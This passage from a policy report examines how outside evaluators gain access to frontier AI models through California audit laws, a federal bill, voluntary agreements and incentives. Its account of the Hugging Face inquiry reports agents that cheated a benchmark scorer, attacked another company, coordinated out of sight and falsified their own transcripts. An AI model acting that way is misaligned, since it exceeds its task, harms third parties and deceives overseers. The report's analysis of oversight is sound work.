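California could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical skill. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the report also recommends that the state consider having officials assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has raised the same conflict of interest.

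Having officials assign auditors would deal with the pressure to please clients better than conflict-of-interest rules would. An auditor with no shares in a developer and no former colleagues there can still want next year's contract. If officials chose the auditor, it would not lose the client by writing a harsh report. However, it might want to please the officials instead, and they could choose unsuitable auditors if they did not understand which teams were good at biology and which at cybersecurity. The state could begin with the largest developers, where an auditor has the most to gain from keeping the client happy.

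The report proposes to fund CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. In a hypothetical example, if ten developers each paid $5 million a year for audits, a 10% surcharge would raise $5 million. That would buy useful computing time for researchers but would cover little of the cost of building a large cluster. The surcharge also makes sense only if audits are compulsory, because under a voluntary system only the developers that agreed to be audited would pay it. Even with compulsory audits, a developer could pay less by choosing a less thorough audit, unless the state fixed the scope.

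Some of the other recommendations would reverse concessions that the legislature made in 2025. They would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, widen the definition of a reportable incident and shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research. An auditor would need the developer's compute logs to check that figure, so the disclosure would be much more useful alongside an audit.

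The proposed power to shut down a model in an emergency attracted the most attention. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and OES would have to investigate afterwards. Unless auditors already had access, much of the evidence for such an order would have to come from the developer.

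All of these are recommendations, and California needs new legislation to act on them. Jefferson Public Radio reports that legislators can propose bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign and has promised to move quickly with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown powers. His promise, as reported, did not mention compulsory audits, but these may have public support. A Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026 found that about three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation without endorsing every proposal.

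The report deals only with catastrophic risk. Its co-authors argue that a system of licensed auditors would make it easier to examine other harms later, such as discrimination. This is partly right, since licensing and independence rules could carry over. But an auditor who can test whether a model would help someone build weapons may have no experience of employment law.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

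The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the federal government much deeper access than any state has proposed. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it before it took effect.

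The bill would require a developer to give the department, on request, its code, training data, model weights, architecture details and anything else the department needed for its evaluation. Illinois lets a developer keep its files on its own premises, but under this bill the weights could go to the government. The department already runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, so it might be able to run a model without the developer's help. The developer would then be unable to swap the answers, as in Goyal and colleagues' second experiment, or to watch the questions and prepare for them. However, the government would have to protect a second copy of the extremely valuable weights from theft.

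The department would attack the models with methods at least as strong as those it expected real adversaries to use. Some tests would be classified, and it would arrange outside assessments and blind evaluations where feasible. Developers would receive formal reports on the risks. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including options for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

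No developer could deploy a covered model, or release its weights publicly, without complying. Developers that broke this rule or refused to take part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine alone seems too low to stop companies from treating it as a business expense, although Biometric Update thinks the penalty would probably do so. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum would be less than 2% of its revenue. In the earlier example, a developer lost $100 million in sales by delaying a release for a month, or about $3.3 million a day. It would save money by launching early and paying the minimum fine. The ban would be a stronger deterrent if a court could enforce it directly or if the fine rose with the company's revenue.

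The federal bill also concentrates on the period before deployment. Daniel Ho, a professor at Stanford, has said that pre-deployment testing is important but not enough, and has urged lawmakers to add a system for reporting harm after release. According to Biometric Update, the bill has no standing system for incident reports. SB 53 has one but does not provide for access. A law that combined SB 53's incident reporting with the federal bill's access provisions would let officials use an incident report to decide which model to examine and which logs to request.

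One clause would have the department develop options for government control, potentially including nationalisation, if its tests suggested that artificial superintelligence was likely. Developers could reasonably worry that cooperating would strengthen the case for taking over their business. Removing the clause would ease that worry without reducing the department's access to the models.

### The White House vetting idea

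In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a milder form of federal access. Hatheway recounts a *New York Times* report that an executive order might create a working group of officials and industry executives to develop ways for the government to see new models before the public did. In one version, the National Security Agency, the White House's cyber office and the director of national intelligence would oversee the reviews. These agencies could draw on classified knowledge of cyberattacks, but they would have little reason to examine a model for discrimination or privacy problems.

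A day later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before release, but all of them are voluntary and give it no power to require testing.

By the end of September the administration was relying on AI companies to regulate themselves. Mondaq reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. Six companies signed an unenforceable accord at the White House that month. It gives federal agencies no right to see a model before release, and the idea of vetting models has not led to a compulsory review.

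Federal action could still affect the state laws. Hatheway notes that the White House issued an executive order in December 2025 to combat state regulation of AI, and Senator Ted Cruz has pressed for federal rules to replace what he regards as a chaotic patchwork. If Congress overrode the state laws before 2028 without creating a federal audit duty, Illinois's auditors would lose their right of access before they had used it.

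## Voluntary access agreements and their record

No American law yet entitles an outsider to test an unreleased model, so outside testers need the developer's consent. This is usually given in a contract, which either side can propose. METR publishes its standing proposals for working with developers in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI chose the four organisations in its November programme and agreed a separate task with each.

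The contract sets which models the examiner may test, whether the developer switches off the safeguards, how long the work lasts and what the examiner may publish. It may also cover equipment and conversations with staff. A mandate would have to specify most of the same terms, but under a voluntary agreement the developer can refuse any of them. A developer that no longer wants to work with an examiner can also let the contract expire or decline to offer its next model, neither of which is a breach. Even a breach seems to have few consequences for the developer, as SecureBio's shortened test of Astra showed.

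### Government testing in the US and the UK

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes fairly deep access to the models themselves. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings, which few private evaluators could offer.

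By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some on models that developers had not yet released. The total is hard to interpret because an afternoon's test of one skill and a month's study would each count as one evaluation, and NIST gives no breakdown by developer, length or result. Its announcement also does not specify who may end an agreement or what happens if a developer holds a model back, and it mentions no access to incident records or staff. CAISI's record shows that a government can test unreleased models without a mandate, but it gives the public little basis for judging any particular model.

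The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent for access. In 2024, it and the American institute that became CAISI jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published reports on both tests.

### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then agreed to let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the inquiry's terms and findings, which makes it the best test so far of what voluntary access can achieve.

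The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. On 29 July they agreed seven questions with OpenAI:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
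- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for inquiries of this kind. OpenAI asked for the last one.

The agreement left no one outside OpenAI to answer three other questions from METR's proposal: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Because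 the METR inquiry did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, it can neither support nor rebut this allegation.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to a key internal system on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The agreement did not let the investigators check the reason for the first date. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

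OpenAI barred the investigators from querying the main model, saying that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not rerun an episode with one detail changed, for example by giving an agent a solvable task to see whether it still cheated. They had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems and had to ask for each dataset. They did speak to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

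### Three visits instead of one

OpenAI and METR had planned a single two-day visit, but the investigators made three, each lasting about two days, because they could show that their data was incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Estimated share of relevant activity | What the investigators could conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown | Nothing with confidence |
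| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% | How agents reasoned, with a warning that important events might be missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% | The published findings |

The investigators measured the transcripts' completeness by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searching the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. In the sample from the second visit, 15 messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of these to an author. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample, got the figure of roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set of transcripts. Using the fuller set, the investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to a specific action and six more only to an agent.

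This is a practical way to detect missing documents. The message board served as an independent list of what the transcripts should contain. An auditor could use the same method elsewhere, for example by sampling a company's security alerts and asking for the incident report for each.

The extra data changed the findings, because the investigators learned only during the third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. Under the original two-day plan, they would have published without knowing that some of their evidence was false. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the work, and METR thanks it. But the investigators had no right to a second or third visit. When they proposed a broader set of data on 3 August, OpenAI at first declined to assemble it because of the time required.

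OpenAI also controlled the speed of the work through its rate limit, which capped how much text the investigators' AI tools could process per minute. The limit began at 40 million tokens a minute and rose to 400 million by the third visit. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 3 million tokens each, one pass through them all would take over an hour and a half at the first limit and about ten minutes at the last. The investigators made twelve such passes, which would have taken more than 19 hours of a two-day visit at the original limit.

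### What the inquiry found

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

The attack grew out of attempts to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved as intended. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for a general way to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's question about the benchmark was therefore fair, but the benchmark's flaws explain only why the agents wanted to cheat, not why hundreds of them were willing to attack another company to do it.

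Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning text that the attack lay outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained records that the agent had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but could not rule out subtler cases.

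OpenAI stated that it never intended to release the research model. Product tests shortly before launch would not have covered it, which supports Apollo Research's case for earlier access. This also suggests that a government agreement limited to models intended for release would leave a large gap.

The biggest weakness in the evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Again assuming 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, per transcript, a person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly a century of full-time work to read every transcript. The investigators checked samples by hand and found that the model made errors, often missed what mattered and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, since other copies of it had joined the attack.

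Greenblatt himself called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to TNW. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the human time available was completely inadequate. The investigators could have reduced the conflict by running another organisation's publicly available model on OpenAI's servers. This would have kept the transcripts on the premises, but a weaker model might have made more mistakes.

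### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited the public version to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. This statement helps readers because they cannot assess undisclosed redactions themselves.

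METR wanted to stay on good terms with developers, and the investigators did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. The investigators acknowledge that these concerns affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the drafts. Readers cannot detect softened wording the way they can see redacted text.

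A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, and suggested that legislators consider compelling it for incidents above a set level of severity. The inquiry partly supports this argument, because most of its gaps came from the scope, dates and time that OpenAI allowed. However, the shortage of human readers would also have been a problem for an official investigator.

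### The pledges of September 2026

Public alarm about the breach led to larger promises. On 12 September, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in widening access for outside evaluators (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems.

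Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted every frontier company to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise. They said evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. They also said no frontier company should own an evaluator, have other significant business with it or make the evaluator's payment depend on its findings.

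The White House accord followed at the end of the month. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* lists the signatories as Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The accord commits the companies to less than Altman had promised, because a company can work with outside auditors without giving them anything like an employee's access.

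### What the companies then agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November.

| Examiner and company | Task | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or certain details of model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors | Agreed claims, models, periods and staff |
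| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Except in the excluded categories, Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction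 was justified.

These terms are much better than those of the Hugging Face inquiry, but Anthropic does not offer them to every evaluator. It has three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. SecureBio, in the lowest, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. "Independent evaluation" can therefore mean very different degrees of freedom at the same company, so readers need to know an evaluator's tier. The top tier's terms will not be properly tested until METR wants to publish something that Anthropic would rather keep private.

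OpenAI's embedded assessment pilots give assessors substantial technical access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will work on site and report to both the company and the public.

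OpenAI's contract with Apollo Research limits what information the evaluators receive and which staff they may speak to. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

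Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend and Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If the logs are outside the agreed scope and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo cannot report that the system was off. It can still tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, which is a real improvement on saying nothing.

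Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but a weaker one of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI linked the pilots to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge.

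Goodfire's role fits the open letter's conditions least well. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may still make models safer, but the arrangement is closer to hiring a specialist than to submitting to an examination.

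METR's contract with Anthropic lets it look at anything in the company's risk work that the contract does not exclude, whereas Apollo's contract with OpenAI lets it look only at what the contract includes. The difference matters most when an examiner finds something unexpected, because Apollo would have to negotiate before following up signs of trouble in a model outside the agreed list.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

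Access to staff also depends on whether staff feel safe talking. On 1 October OpenAI said it had parted with three people. News reports identified them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and KJZZ reports that two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken the trust essential to their work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said that the misconduct went beyond this and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

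The employees dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the inquiry. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude that working closely with outsiders could get them fired.

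The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not disclosed what the three shared, and the three have an interest in defending their conduct. OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations in their open letter, which include continued work with outside researchers. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but that has not happened so far, since METR was among the assessors OpenAI announced in November.

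Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could still make voluntary access less useful, because engineers who don't know what they may share will probably say less to an examiner. A contract can help by setting this out in writing, as Anthropic's list of exclusions does. OpenAI's system of approved contacts also gives staff some clarity, but it lets the company choose who speaks to examiners.

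### Which developers take part

Voluntary agreements give outside evaluators access only to companies that choose to take part. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, published between March 2023 and September 2026. It produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

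METR has also tried examining companies instead of individual models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared models and internal information so that METR could assess whether AI agents inside their companies might start running without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, not only when a company releases a product, and ran a second between August and October. This addresses the problem that the Hugging Face research model exposed, but only at developers that agree to take part. If the developer of a closed model refuses, METR can still test the version customers use after its release, with the safeguards on.

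## Legal and financial incentives for access

A government that can't or won't compel a developer to give examiners access can try to make refusal less attractive. In the earlier formula, an incentive raises B, the reward for granting access, or lowers C, its cost. Incentives differ in who pays and in how easily a developer can collect the benefit without revealing much.

| Incentive | What the developer does | What it gains | Who pays | Easiest way to game it |
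| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection in lawsuits | Undergoes an audit | Evidence of care, or a stronger defence | Injured people, if the protection is too strong | Hire a lenient auditor |
| Research safe harbour | Promises not to sue or suspend good-faith testers | Early warning of flaws | The developer, mainly in staff time | Define "good faith" narrowly |
| Government contracts | Accepts tests and reporting duties | Sales | Taxpayers | Vouch for its own product |
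| Insurance | Admits the insurer's assessor | Cheaper or wider cover | The developer, through premiums | Show the assessor only its safest product |
| Free API credits | Gives researchers queries | Findings and goodwill | The developer | Choose friendly researchers |

### What an audit is worth in court under SB 813

California considered a much bigger reward for audits than the one it adopted. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out earlier versions of the bill, in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. At first, certification was an affirmative defence, so a developer could have defeated a claim for personal injury or property damage by proving that its model was certified at the time of the harm, even if the model had caused it. A later version offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so a court would have assumed the developer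 was careful unless the injured person proved otherwise.

Legislators removed both protections, so the developer gets no immunity and the injured person doesn't have to prove anything extra. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer can offer the audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, and the judge or jury decides how much weight to give it.

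The audit must follow a standard identified under the Act, which gave California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the system. Newsom's September order brought that work forward. The court clause doesn't mention IVOs, so an IVO's assessment has the same legal status as another auditor's, although the state's designation might impress a jury. The clause also doesn't require the audit's result to be favourable. If the developer ignored an auditor's warning about the fault that later caused the harm, the audit would help the injured person.

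Courts would probably have considered such an audit anyway, because companies accused of negligence often cite their compliance with industry practice. The Act may therefore add very little. The following figures are invented and assume that a developer faces a $100 million claim and has a 40% chance of losing without an audit.

| Legal effect of the audit | Chance of losing | Expected loss | Value of the audit |
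| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant evidence (as enacted) | 38% | $38 million | $2 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | 20% | $20 million | $20 million |
| Affirmative defence | 0% | $0 | $40 million |

If access costs the developer $30 million, as in the earlier example, only the affirmative defence is worth having. But the defence would leave people harmed by a certified model without compensation, and it would give developers the strongest reason to look for a lenient certifier. A legislature could limit the damage by granting the defence only to developers whose auditors received everything on a published list of materials.

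SB 813 gives an IVO no right to see a model or any records, and it expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The agency might be able to include minimum access requirements in the standards it identifies, so that an audit based on a few policy documents would not qualify. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding, but it need not report what it found at each company.

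The Act also made an IVO's assessment a weaker signal of safety to the public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the version of the bill that reached committee in July required an IVO to have the expertise to judge whether a system substantially exceeded the legal minimum. The enacted definition requires only expertise in assessing risks and choosing the methods for doing so. A developer that advertises an IVO's assessment is therefore not necessarily claiming that its model is safer than the law requires.

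### AB 1405's register of auditors

California's second law regulates auditors but still doesn't require developers to use one. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This would probably include checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 safety framework, but it might not include testing whether a model can help someone culture a pathogen, so capability evaluators might not have to register.

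Registration is closer to a public listing than a licence. The auditor must describe its services, certifications and procedures, and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

The independence rules are more demanding:

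- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control system that it designed for the developer.
- It may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit.

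An earlier version of the last rule would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version lets them apply for one as soon as they finish the report, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards instead.

The most useful provision for access requires the auditor to describe in its report any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access available to it. If a developer withheld its incident logs, for example, the auditor would have to say so. However, the auditor gives the report to the developer, and the law does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The two laws may work better together, because a developer that relied on its audit in court would probably have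 to show the other side the report, including any gaps it describes.

Auditors will fund the register through annual fees capped at the reasonable cost of running it. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme. If the enacted version cost $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000. A large accounting firm could pass that on to clients, but a small nonprofit might struggle to pay it.

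Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements. That seems the best way to understand them, since neither gives a reluctant developer much reason to open its files, but a later mandate could rely on their definitions and list of auditors.

### Safe harbours for uninvited testers

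Many outside tests need no special access because the researcher uses the same product as any customer. But customers must accept the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and researchers who study jailbreaks have to make such attempts.

Suppose a doctoral student sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model to measure how many it refuses. The requests look much like criminal misuse, so the developer's monitoring software may flag them and the developer may suspend the account. This would interrupt the experiment, and the rest of the laboratory might also lose a tool it uses for unrelated work. A lawsuit is less likely, but the threat of one could still persuade a cautious university to stop the project.

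Under a safe harbour, the developer addresses these risks with two promises. The first is not to sue researchers who test its products in good faith and follow certain rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. The second is not to suspend their accounts, or to restore them quickly if it suspends them by mistake. The second promise matters more to the student, because the developer can end the research by closing the account even if it never sues.

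Developers have reason to be cautious, because criminals can also claim to be researchers. Registering projects in advance would help distinguish the two, but a developer that approves the projects can reject those likely to embarrass it. A university or public agency could approve projects instead. The definition of good faith creates a similar problem, because a developer's promise gives researchers little protection if the developer decides afterwards whether they acted in good faith.

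The protection researchers receive also depends on a programme's scope. OpenAI's bug bounty programme, opened in 2023, authorised good-faith research into security flaws but excluded the content of prompts and replies. It therefore gave some protection to a researcher who found a way into customers' accounts, but not to one who found that the model gave racist answers.

American law only partly protects researchers who test AI systems. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking statute. That policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover testing a hiring tool for bias, which is not obviously security research. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks so that they could test AI systems. The Copyright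 Office recommended against it, largely because the barriers the researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed.

AB 1405 could make matters worse for uninvited testers in California. It defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party, but its ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person". An academic who independently checks whether a company's controls meet state law might therefore need to register. The agency could settle this by stating in its regulations that unpaid public-interest research is not a covered audit.

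Even a generous safe harbour protects researchers only while they use what the developer already sells. This black-box access is valuable for studying bias and jailbreaks, but it doesn't let researchers examine training runs or incident records.

### Conditions in government contracts

Governments buy a lot of software and can require access as a condition of purchase. California's *Executive Order N-5-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 March 2026, describes public procurement as one of the most powerful tools for shaping the market. It gave two state departments until 28 July to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts.

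Under the order, a company would "attest to and explain" its policies on illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights. This requires much less than access, because the company could do it with a well-written document and never let an official test its model. The company might lose the contract for a false statement, but only if the state discovered it was false.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implements a presidential order that language models bought by the federal government must be reliable and free from ideological bias. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of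 existing contracts.

A newer rule lets the government run its own tests. A clause on language models from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the federal government, took effect on 19 October 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the answers worse.

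The clause also gives agencies limited access to the system's workings. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, when a model searches for documents or takes several steps to complete a task, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail through an API. The contractor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. An agency could find out that an AI assistant consulted the wrong database, but the clause gives it no right to inspect activations or test a helpful-only version.

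GSA narrowed the rule after companies objected to earlier drafts. It now applies only if the language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A contractor might therefore avoid the clause by presenting the model as an incidental part of a larger product.

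The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a contractor selling a service built on another company's model remains responsible for meeting the rules, but may depend on the model's developer to learn about changes and security incidents. If the developer refuses to help, the government can punish only the contractor. The developer faces pressure only if enough contractors threaten to switch to another model.

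Procurement works best for forms of access that cost the developer little. A developer that expects $20 million in profit from a contract will readily accept automated tests that cost it $200,000, but not access that costs it $30 million in staff time and delay, as in the earlier example. A procurement condition also covers only what the government buys. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for sale, so a purchasing rule would not have opened it to examination.

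### What an insurer would want to see

An insurer that has to pay for an AI system's mistakes has a financial reason to examine the system. It can charge less to a company that lets an assessor inspect its system, or refuse to cover one that does not. Unlike an auditor hired to produce a certificate, the insurer loses money if the assessment understates the risk.

Some insurers already assess AI products as part of offering cover. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered cover since 2018 for AI systems that perform worse than promised, and it assesses each system before agreeing to insure it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. Both deal mainly with how a product performs in use, which an insurer can usually assess from test results and claims history,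 without records of a developer's training runs.

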